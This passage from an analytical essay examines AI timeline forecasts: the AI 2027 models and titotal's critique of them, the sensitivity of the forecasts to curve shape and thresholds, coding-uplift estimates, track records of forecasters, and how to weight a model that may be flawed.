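The choice between Jurkovic's threshold and Lifland's moves the date by 28 months if every doubling takes the same time, but by only 8 months if each doubling takes less time than the last. Choosing the second curve therefore makes the forecast much less sensitive to the threshold, the input that people disagree about most.

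She has also made the starting point nearly irrelevant. If AI systems in March 2025 could only do tasks that took a person 15 nanoseconds, shrinking doubling times would still bring them to 250-hour tasks in just under 45 months. With a constant doubling time, they would need 17 years. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal reports that a Reddit user tried this starting value in the forecasters' program. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. Lifland later accepted that this was unreasonable. He said he would have thought rapid acceleration much less likely if the horizon had started that low, but the program used the same probability for every starting horizon.

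The faster curve, which Lifland gave a 45% weight, also strongly affects the median of the whole forecast. If all the simulations using it finish before the others, the median comes when another 5% of all simulations have finished, which is about the fastest tenth of the remaining 55%. The median then depends very little on the typical simulation with steady doublings. Widening the range of possible doubling times can make the median earlier, because it makes that fastest tenth faster.

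### Why would doublings get shorter?

Lifland and Jurkovic mainly argued that someone who can carry out a one-month project already knows how to plan, notice mistakes and change course, so a two-month project requires few new skills. Going from one day to two may require more. A note in AI 2027 suggested that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. That roughly matches the 10% figure, because each of those steps covers about six doublings and 0.9⁶ is 0.53.

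titotal, who is a computational physicist, doubts that this holds for language models. They learn from huge numbers of examples, and people publish far more tutorials and worked solutions for short tasks than for year-long projects. The argument about skills might be correct, but nobody had measured how much harder each step is.

Lifland made a second argument on AXRP. If AI eventually beats the best humans at tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite. A steady exponential never becomes infinite, so the trend must bend upwards at some point. This is a reasonable argument for an eventual bend, but it doesn't show whether the bend comes in 2027 or 2053. The argument also depends on how people define the horizon. The forecasters conceded in the original write-up that a system's success rate might keep falling on longer tasks even if it always did better than a human, and then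 the horizon would stay finite.

Near the end of the 10% curve, the shrinking doublings take the horizon from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks. It is hard to see what would cause this jump, because companies could hardly build new data centres or train a very different system in that time, and the model counts AI's own contribution to research separately.

Lifland told AXRP that he had chosen 10%, a factor of 0.9, because it seemed "roughly reasonable". The original program gave it no range, though few inputs mattered more. A graph that the team published with AI 2027 used 15% instead. Lifland said they chose this figure so that the curve would reach a superhuman coder at about the right time for the story. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, using 15% instead of 10% moves the point at which the horizon becomes infinite from 45 months to 30. The graph was only meant to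 illustrate the scenario, and the team apologised for not labelling it clearly, but it shows how easily forecasters can fit the shape of a curve to a date they already have.

### Two curves through the same data

Fitting curves to METR's early results, which covered only 11 AI systems, did not settle the shape. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers. In the first, as in AI 2027, each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, about 8.4% less in the best fit. The second speeds up more gently. They fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite time horizon, while the second gives a few months.

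The solar forecasts described earlier had a milder version of this problem. Moore's law and Wright's law both fitted past prices, and their forecasts stayed close together as long as production kept growing at the same rate. The two curves here diverge within five years even if nothing else changes.

titotal also drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, without endorsing any of them or claiming that they were equally likely.

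| Story behind the curve | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's faster curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's trend since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
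| Progress levels off at a horizon of about 10 hours | Never | Never |

New data have since weakened the case for some of these curves. The first has failed, because in August 2026 the AI Futures Project was still forecasting the easier Automated Coder as a future event. The last also looks less likely now that METR's 50% horizon has passed 10 hours, although the ceiling in titotal's graph was arbitrary and could be higher. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), newly tested systems continued the fast growth that began in 2024, which counts against the slower trend since 2019. The data still don't show whether this fast growth is steady or gently speeding up, and those two curves reach either threshold about two years apart.

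### A fitted curve that the simulation left out

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their second model, "benchmarks and gaps". It begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which both people and AI systems have been scored. The forecasters asked when AI would reach a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best humans. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6.

AI 2027 fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores and found that AI would reach 1.5 sometime in 2026. This required guessing where the curve would level off, and AI 2027 chose a score of about 2.0. Changing this ceiling by 0.25 moved the date by about half a year, but all the ceilings tested were above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the fitted curve levelled off just above the scores that AI had already reached.

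The forecasters replied that such a low ceiling made no sense, because METR's own solutions to the tasks score 1.0. They were right to use that knowledge, since the top of an S-shaped curve is hard to estimate from its early points and has to be set using other information.

A more serious problem was that the simulation didn't use the fitted curve. Each forecaster had entered a range of dates by hand instead.

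| Source | 80% range for reaching a score of 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Fitted curve | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |

titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the charge after finding the hand-set ranges in a table in the write-up. The complaint that remained was that a reader would think the curve had produced the input. Lifland replied that the curve had informed the ranges, which also reflected other considerations, and agreed to say so more clearly. He had a good reason to adjust it, since the first three months of 2025 had passed without a new record. But a graph of fitted data makes an input look measured, and here both forecasters had set it by judgement.

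### The same model with a later date

After RE-Bench, the second model adds up the further steps an AI would need to become a superhuman coder. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates for the same steps. The table gives medians in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Step | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Handling month-long tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Working in very large codebases | 3 | 11 |
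| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 18.3 |
| Managing several linked projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Learning the special skills of AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of the medians** | **42.5** | **74.6** |

FutureSearch used the same range as Lifland for RE-Bench and expected AI to master month-long tasks sooner than he did. It expected nearly all the other steps to take much longer, and its median for the superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland. The forecasters had their best data for two steps, handling month-long tasks and becoming fast and cheap enough. FutureSearch expected the second of these to take about twice as long as Lifland did. Most of the four-year disagreement comes from the remaining steps, which the forecasters estimated much less rigorously. The relocation objection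 applies well to those steps, though a reader can at least see which ones they are.

In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, FutureSearch's forecasters wrote that they like model-based forecasts "a lot more than vibe-based forecasts", but warned that working within a model makes it hard to consider every factor. For example, they thought the definition of a superhuman coder made it easy to overlook how much work goes into deciding which approach to try first and dividing a project among many AI agents.

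FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) gives three broader reasons for its later date: research bottlenecks, commercial pressures on AI companies, and government intervention. A year after the original forecast, FutureSearch moved its median only from 2032 to 2031. It did so partly because some events had resembled the AI 2027 story, such as a dispute between the US government and Anthropic. Those events are weak evidence of how long any of the steps in the table will take.

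### Counting AI's help with research

AI 2027's models also gave earlier dates because they assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. With Lifland's median inputs, the curve with shrinking doubling times by itself reaches his threshold in the spring of 2028, but the full time-horizon model gave January 2027. The assumed speedup accounts for most of the difference. The model applied it even to the simulations with "steady" doublings, so those also grew faster than an exponential. The forecasters agreed that they should have made this clearer.

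titotal tested the assumption by running it backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. Like the hindcasts of solar prices, this check used the past to test a rule that people had written for the future.

The modellers later found a mistake in the program that helps to explain the result. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. The modellers meant to let the extra speed (0.1 today and 7.5 at the end) grow exponentially. Halfway there, research should have been

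1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) = 1.87 times as fast.

The program left out the step of subtracting 1 and adding it back, so it calculated

1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1) = 3.06.

The intended formula never gives a speed below 1, however far back someone runs it, so titotal's strange result for 2022 came from the mistake. Correcting the mistake moved the median date about nine months later.

The model also had a deeper structural error. It assumed that if AI made researchers twice as fast, software would improve twice as fast for as long as the speedup lasted. But researchers find the easiest improvements first. As Lifland explained to AXRP, an AI that would speed up today's research enormously would achieve very little if software were already close to its limits. AI 2027's model left out these diminishing returns, which Davidson's earlier model had included.

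### Replies and first changes

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, awarded a $500 prize for the mistakes the critique had found, and dropped one of their arguments that each doubling would take less time than the last. They still thought a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was a serious possibility. In their view, forecasters have to estimate some factors by intuition, because leaving out every factor without good data would omit things that matter. They also challenged their critics to build a better model. titotal declined to offer one, saying it would probably be just as unreliable.

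Both positions have some merit. A model that ignores AI's help with research in effect assumes the help is zero, which is also a guess. But the modellers' reply doesn't justify any particular curve, and the best available model can still be a poor one.

Lifland had already revised the models in May 2025 in response to earlier feedback. He replaced the 10% figure with a range and allowed the doublings to start shrinking later, because he finds the argument about skills more convincing for very long tasks. His medians moved from 2027 to 2029 in the first model and from 2028 to 2030 in the second. titotal thought the new curves were no better supported, since nothing in the data showed when the doublings would start to shrink.

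### Five years from a change of model

The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, replaced both earlier models. It relates the time horizon to effective compute instead of calendar dates. This matters because AI companies can't keep increasing their spending and staff at the present rate for long, and a trend plotted against dates would miss the resulting slowdown. The model also accounts for diminishing returns and the limited supply of computers for running experiments.

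With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the shift by cause.

| Change | Years later |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for the time horizon | 1 |
| AI helps less with research before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 |
| Companies add computing power and staff more slowly | 1 |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 |
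| **Total** | **5** |

Only about 0.6 of those five years came from new measurements showing that the 80% horizon was growing more slowly than the median inputs had implied. At least three years came from correcting or extending the way the model handles research. These changes improved the model, and publishing it had helped people find some of its faults. Lifland's original 80% range for the time-horizon model, 2025 to 2039, also included the new date. But such a range mainly reflects uncertainty about the inputs, and the structural errors listed here all made the date too early.

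The shape of the curve still mattered in the new model. Kokotajlo found that replacing his superexponential trend with a steady one moved his date for the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. If he also assumed the horizon would keep doubling every four months, as it had recently, the date was 2030. He wasn't sure he should have kept the same threshold in these tests, because his idea of what a long time horizon means depended on the shape of the trend.

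Lifland now chooses the curve's shape more carefully. He gives a 90% chance to some form of superexponential growth, with a wide range for its strength. To set that range, he first judged how hard it would be to get from one task length to another, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. He then fitted the curve to those answers, giving some weight to how well it matched past data. This makes it harder to choose a shape that gives a familiar date, but the result still depends on his judgement. He told AXRP that relying on people's intuitions is an "unavoidable problem" until forecasters can agree on a trend and what its levels mean.

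The AI Futures Project's next update, in April 2026, moved its forecasts earlier instead. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. They based that change on measurements, but Kokotajlo also cut his threshold from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With steady four-month doublings, the lower threshold alone makes the date about six months earlier.

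Lifland's new doubling time was 4.5 months, the same as he had used in AI 2027. His first time-horizon model had given 2027 for the superhuman coder, while his median was now 2030 for an easier milestone. Most of that difference must have come from parts of the forecast other than the doubling time.

### Measuring the speed-up directly

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project wanted a better way to set the threshold, so it added two alternatives to the time horizon. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The other is the revenue of the leading AI company. Each of these three "anchors" gives an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and the model then calculates when a company will have that much.

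The forecasters give coding uplift the most weight. They explain it with a simple rule, that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves only the gain. If the gain doubles every D months, the time to reach the uplift of an Automated Coder is

months = D × log2((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes.

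| Uplift now | Gain doubles every | Uplift needed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |

The main uncertainty is now the starting value rather than the threshold. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the figure that the full model gives, adds less than four months. Kokotajlo treats a starting value of 1.04 as something like a lower bound, because METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study of programmers. METR thought those figures were too low, since people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. At the high end, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4 in April 2026. Starting from 4 instead of 1.04 moves the date by 31 months.

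The growth rate is also uncertain. In surveys of Anthropic employees, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months. The gain, which is uplift minus one, grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the newer AI system was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because colleagues he respects thought progress was slower. The two surveys are also hard to compare, because the first figure is a median from 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

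The forecasters suspect that employees overestimate how much AI helps them, but argue that this wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless the bias had grown. That holds if employees exaggerate the gain by a constant factor, but the calculation changes a lot if they exaggerate total uplift by a constant factor instead. For example, if every reported uplift is 20% too high, the true gain rose from 0.04 to 2.33, which is almost six doublings instead of fewer than four.

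Better studies may be difficult to run. METR was still trying to measure uplift, but the AXRP host, who worked there when he interviewed Lifland, said it no longer really could because programmers were unwilling to give up AI for a comparison. For now, a forecaster has to choose between time horizons, which METR can measure better but nobody knows how to turn into a threshold, and uplift, which has a clearer threshold but whose current level is poorly measured.

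### Do three matching dates count three times?

The revenue anchor uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests of AI systems. So far, the leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue the company would have when the Automated Coder arrives. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expect revenue growth to slow soon, so they set the current rate at five- to sevenfold a year.

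All three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. This agreement struck Kokotajlo because he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce, and it made him slightly more confident in the forecast.

Three independent methods would justify some extra confidence. If each method's date is typically off by two years and the errors are independent, the average of the three is typically off by about 1.2 years. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by about 1.9 years, so the second and third methods add almost no accuracy.

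There are two good reasons to expect a high correlation. First, the three anchors differ only in how they set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. They share the rest of the model, including its forecasts for computing power and for AI's help with research, so a mistake there would move every date in the same direction. Second, when a company releases a much better coding system, the system's time horizon, the uplift its users report and the company's revenue are all likely to rise, whether or not the system is any closer to replacing a whole coding staff.

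The same few people also chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledge that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Lifland did look at the results of the simple uplift rule before he set his uplift inputs. Each anchor also has at least one loosely constrained guess, such as the one-year threshold that Kokotajlo had lowered from three years in April. The agreement is still some evidence, because the methods could have given dates decades apart. It would be stronger evidence if separate groups had chosen the inputs for each anchor without seeing one another's dates.

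The August forecasts also use a slightly different definition from the earlier ones. They assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown. Only some of the forecasters had already been assuming this, so part of any change since December may come from the new definition.

The Q3.5 update moved the dates earlier again after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The uplift rule gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. If the gain from AI grew twice as fast as Kokotajlo assumed in August, it would reach the level of an Automated Coder in about 11 months instead of 21. It would take 16 months at the low end of METR's range (1.3 times the historical rate) and 7 months at the high end (3 times). Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time may already include some of this acceleration, in which case the true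 effect would be smaller.

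## Scoring the forecasts and deciding how far to trust the model

Nobody can yet score forecast dates for transformative technologies, but forecasters have made predictions about nearer events, such as benchmark scores, company revenue and a medal in a mathematics competition. Those predictions give some evidence of whether forecasting models do better than unaided judgement. The strength of that evidence depends on who graded the predictions and whether people would have heard about them if they had failed.

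### The 2022 tournament

The tournament that supplied the superforecasters' inputs for Cotra's model does well on both counts. Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions with fixed wording and refined their answers in teams. Of the 172 questions, 38 have now resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute graded its own tournament, but it wrote the questions years earlier and scored all 38, so it couldn't leave out the ones forecasters got wrong.

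Four of the results concern AI. Three are scores on tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
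|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

On the olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% has a score of 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 baseline. One such miss proves little, since about one in 43 events that a calibrated forecaster calls 2.3% likely should happen. But all four misses were in the same direction, so they probably reflect one large mistake about language models rather than four separate ones.

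The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Making every expert forecast of technology more optimistic, as the solar results in an earlier section might suggest, would have improved the AI forecasts but made these worse.

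The institute also compared people with two simple models, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to give weak evidence that the median beat the no-change model, but not that it beat the trend model.

This is the closest to a fair comparison between models and judgement on questions of this kind, and the models did at least as well. However, the Forecasting Research Institute points out that the questions favoured the models. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule applied to AGI would predict every year that it won't arrive, and would be right until the year it did.

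Asking the same people for a model's inputs would not have corrected their AI forecasts. As the comparison with Cotra's inputs showed, the superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow slowly. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* finds that the experts did too. The experts' answers implied growth of 6% to 20% a year, while another Epoch AI model allowed for 34% to 91%. Both groups also expected slower algorithmic progress than Epoch AI did.

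Accuracy on the 38 questions doesn't show whose long-range views to trust, because the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better at this mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. Reciprocal scoring can't detect a mistake the whole group shares, such as the olympiad forecast.

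A more direct test comes in 2030, the deadline for a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

### Forecasts one year ahead

One-year forecasts have had mixed results. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned skilled forecasters to predict benchmark scores a year ahead. Their median forecast for the MATH test was about 13%, and the best system went on to score about 50%. Steinhardt published the forecasts before anyone knew the answer and wrote about the failure afterwards.

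A later survey, which asked people to predict AI progress during 2025, produced much better forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median answers were about right on RE-Bench (AI research tasks) and FrontierMath (difficult mathematics), and fairly close on OSWorld (using a computer) and SWE-bench Verified (fixing software). On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median was 20 percentage points too low. Because the survey had fixed its questions in advance, this bad result was reported along with the good ones. The grades were not entirely settled, though, because the OSWorld result rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after the article appeared.

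The Cybench miss bears on the choice between models and judgement. A few dozen respondents had explained their answers, and the article's tentative diagnosis is that many had argued that the test looked hard instead of extending the benchmark's existing trend. Extending that trend in a straight line would have helped them.

The respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that respondents underestimated growth in AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

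In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Govind Pimpale and colleagues used a forecasting model to make the same kind of prediction. They tested six methods on the past scores of 38 language models. They then used a two-step method, extending the trend in the ratings people give language models in blind comparisons and converting the predicted rating into a benchmark score.

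Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and systems running in a simple, general-purpose setup would score 54%. The best published score at the time was about 81%, and models in a simple setup had reached about 74%. The forecasts were therefore about 6 points too high for the best systems and about 20 points too low for the simple setup. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they left out the recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering.

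The survey's median was also fairly close for the best systems on this benchmark, so the model had no obvious advantage in accuracy. Unlike the survey's, though, the model's steps were visible, so anyone could see which omission might explain the 20-point miss. One benchmark is a very small sample, and scores near 100% leave little room for large errors.

### An expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In late 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the level forecast for the end of 2030, within weeks of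 the survey closing.

A reader's comment under the article makes the miss look smaller. The score comes from only 15 problems, so 14% means about two problems and 33% means five. When the institute asked the question, the four best systems had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. By that measure, GPT-5.2 added two problems to what AI could already solve. The median forecast was still too low, but a gap of three problems is weak evidence of how far the experts' other forecasts fall short.

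In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected the longest horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3.1 hours (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

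A trend line's forecast would have depended on which part of the trend someone used. Starting from 1.5 hours in late April, doubling every 7 months (METR's original figure for 2019 to 2025) gives 3.4 hours by the end of December, exactly the median expert's forecast. Doubling every 4 months, the rate Kokotajlo had adopted that April, gives 6.4 hours. The May result supports the faster rate, although the question stays open until the end of the year.

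The panel's longer forecast is harder to explain. The median expert gave even odds that an AI would reach 8 hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only about 1.2 doublings. The two medians imply that the horizon would double in about seven months during 2026 and then take roughly three years to double again. Some experts may have expected a slowdown, and the two medians may come from different people. But anyone who had written down a curve would have noticed the change of pace and had to justify it. The superforecasters said 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown.

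The panel's date for AGI also needs careful reading. The panel counts a system as AGI only if it is for sale and outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, but both dates are conditional on most panellists agreeing at some point before 2100 that AGI exists. The median probability of that was 80%, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only 0.8 × 50% = 40%. They also gave a 75% chance by 2065 under the same condition, which becomes 60% overall. The overall chance therefore passes 50% somewhere in the late 2050s.

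The institute publishes its questions and forecasts as it goes, so failures should remain on record. But its articles highlight particular results, and most of the panel's questions are still open. The two misses here are early and striking, and may not be typical.

### Forecasters who grade themselves

AI 2027 was a detailed story as well as a model, so readers can check it against events. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI had been progressing at 70% to 90% of the story's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. If the story puts a milestone M months after publication and AI progresses at a fraction v of the story's pace, the milestone arrives M / v months after publication.

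The forecasters say that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates fit an M of about 20 months from April 2025. At 90%, the date would be February 2027.

Some of this record is impressive for a story that many readers found absurd. The section on early 2026 was titled "Coding Automation", and the story put the best Chinese models about six months behind the American leader, close to the latest estimate of about seven. But the forecasters acknowledge that they were badly wrong about public interest in AI, and that China has not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it did in the story by mid-2026. They also doubt that the leading companies have reached the level of security the story described.

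They did the grading themselves, and their choices affected the grade. For the August update they dropped some older predictions, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the story began, which makes actual progress look further behind the forecast. Nothing suggests they did this to get a better result, and they published the misses. Grading by an outsider, using rules fixed in April 2025, would still have been more convincing.

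The pace of events so far can test only the part of the story before coding is automated, which mostly continues existing trends. Most of the drama comes after that, when AI improves itself so quickly that superintelligence follows in about a year.

It isn't clear that a good grade for AI 2027 is evidence that models help. Lifland told AXRP that he made a first draft in early 2024, before METR had published any time horizons, and that the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median at the time. The computing forecasts were made early and used directly in the story, but the timelines model came when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so it mainly explained the forecasters' reasoning. The date that has held up fairly well was largely intuitive, and titotal found many faults in the model built to support it.

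Kokotajlo's earlier forecast is clearer evidence for intuition. He published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, and wrote it as a history of the years to come. He correctly predicted chatbots that people enjoyed talking to, training runs costing $100 million or more, and programmers linking many calls to a language model to handle longer jobs. But he expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, whereas Meta's Cicero system ranked among the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet far more than they have.

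Nobody set rules for grading that essay beforehand, and much of it is too vague to mark right or wrong. It is also famous because so much of it came true. Other people wrote about the 2020s in 2021, but few readers now look for the essays that failed. The essay is good evidence about one forecaster, because he made his predictions in public, but much weaker evidence about how intuition performs in general.

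### Famous dates and moving medians

The same problem affects the older forecasts that people cite in favour of models. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, all compared the growth of computing power with estimates of how much computing the brain does. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each settled on the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has "a surprisingly good track record".

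That assessment is generous, because one of the four dates has failed and the other three haven't arrived yet. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates look good now because other forecasters have moved towards them, not because AGI has arrived. The graders also use a descendant of the same method, and they compare the three men with what their contemporaries "probably would have said" rather than with a collected set of rival forecasts. The assessment still has some merit, since someone who extrapolated the trend in computing power in 2000 would have taken AGI in the 2020s seriously when many people didn't.

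Medians on the forecasting website Metaculus have moved the most. Sarma and colleagues report that its estimates for AGI fell from 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025. In July 2026 the site's median date was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a stricter version that includes robotics. Metaculus keeps its old forecasts and grades questions by published rules, so a failed forecast would be hard to hide, but it can't grade these forecasts until the questions resolve.

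Whatever happens next, a fall of that size over decades means that either the early medians were badly wrong or the recent ones are. A forecaster who expects to lower her date next year should lower it now, so a good forecaster's date should change unpredictably, apart from moving gradually later while the technology hasn't arrived. A real surprise could justify one large change, but it is less likely to justify many small ones in the same direction.

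In these records, extending a measured trend over a year or two predicts about as well as skilled people do, and sometimes better, and people seem to make mistakes when they ignore the trend. None of the records compares a model's arrival date with one from judgement. A forecaster therefore has some reason to trust her model and plenty of reasons to doubt it, so she needs a way to trust it partially.

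### Weighting a model that may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg dealt with this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were thinking about safety arguments for experiments such as the Large Hadron Collider. If physicists calculate that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, the bigger worry may be that the calculation is wrong. The answer should allow for both cases:

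P = P(sound) × model's answer + P(flawed) × fallback.

The fallback is the probability the forecaster would give if she learned that the model was unreliable. Suppose her model gives the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by 2030. She thinks there is a 75% chance that the model is sound, and without it she would say 30%. Her overall probability is

0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%.

A flawed model is one whose answer the forecaster has no reason to rely on, though it may be right by luck. So her fallback shouldn't be the opposite answer. It could be her initial unaided estimate, a base rate like Davidson's, or a mixture of them. It must not come from the model, or she will count the model twice.

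Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg write that an argument can fail because its theory, its model of the situation or its calculation is wrong. AI 2027's timelines model had at least two of these faults. It left out diminishing returns to research, which was a fault in the model, and its program left out a subtraction, which was a fault in the calculation. If no finite time horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder, the theory was wrong as well. Checking for all three faults should keep a forecaster from thinking only about bugs.

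This table shows how the answer depends on the two numbers she has to supply, when the model says 70%.

| Chance the model is sound | Fallback 10% | Fallback 30% | Fallback 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 55% | 60% | 65% |
| 90% | 64% | 66% | 68% |

The more she distrusts the model, the more the fallback matters. The formula also limits how confident any model can make her. With a 25% chance of a flaw and a fallback of 30%, her overall probability must stay between 7.5% and 82.5%, whatever the model's output. This limit is useful for curves like AI 2027's superexponential, which can make an early arrival look almost certain.

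She should average the two forecasts' probabilities for each year and find the median of the result, because averaging the two medians gives a different answer. Suppose she gives the model 75% of the weight and the fallback 25%. The model's median is 2030 and the fallback's is 2060, with only about a 10% chance by the early 2030s. The weighted average of the medians is mid-2037. But the combined probability reaches 50% when the model's own probability reaches (0.5 − 0.25 × 0.1) / 0.75 = 63%. That could be only a year or two after 2030 if most of the model's remaining probability falls soon after that date.

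### How forecasters have adjusted their models

The AI Futures modellers publish both what their models say and what they believe after adjusting.

| Forecast | Model | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, median for the superhuman coder, AI 2027 model | December 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland, median for the Automated Coder, December 2025 | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Halstead, Automated Coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% |
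| Halstead, Automated Coder by January 2035 | Nearly 90% | 80% |
| Kokotajlo, median for the Automated Coder, August 2026 | The model's date | One month earlier |

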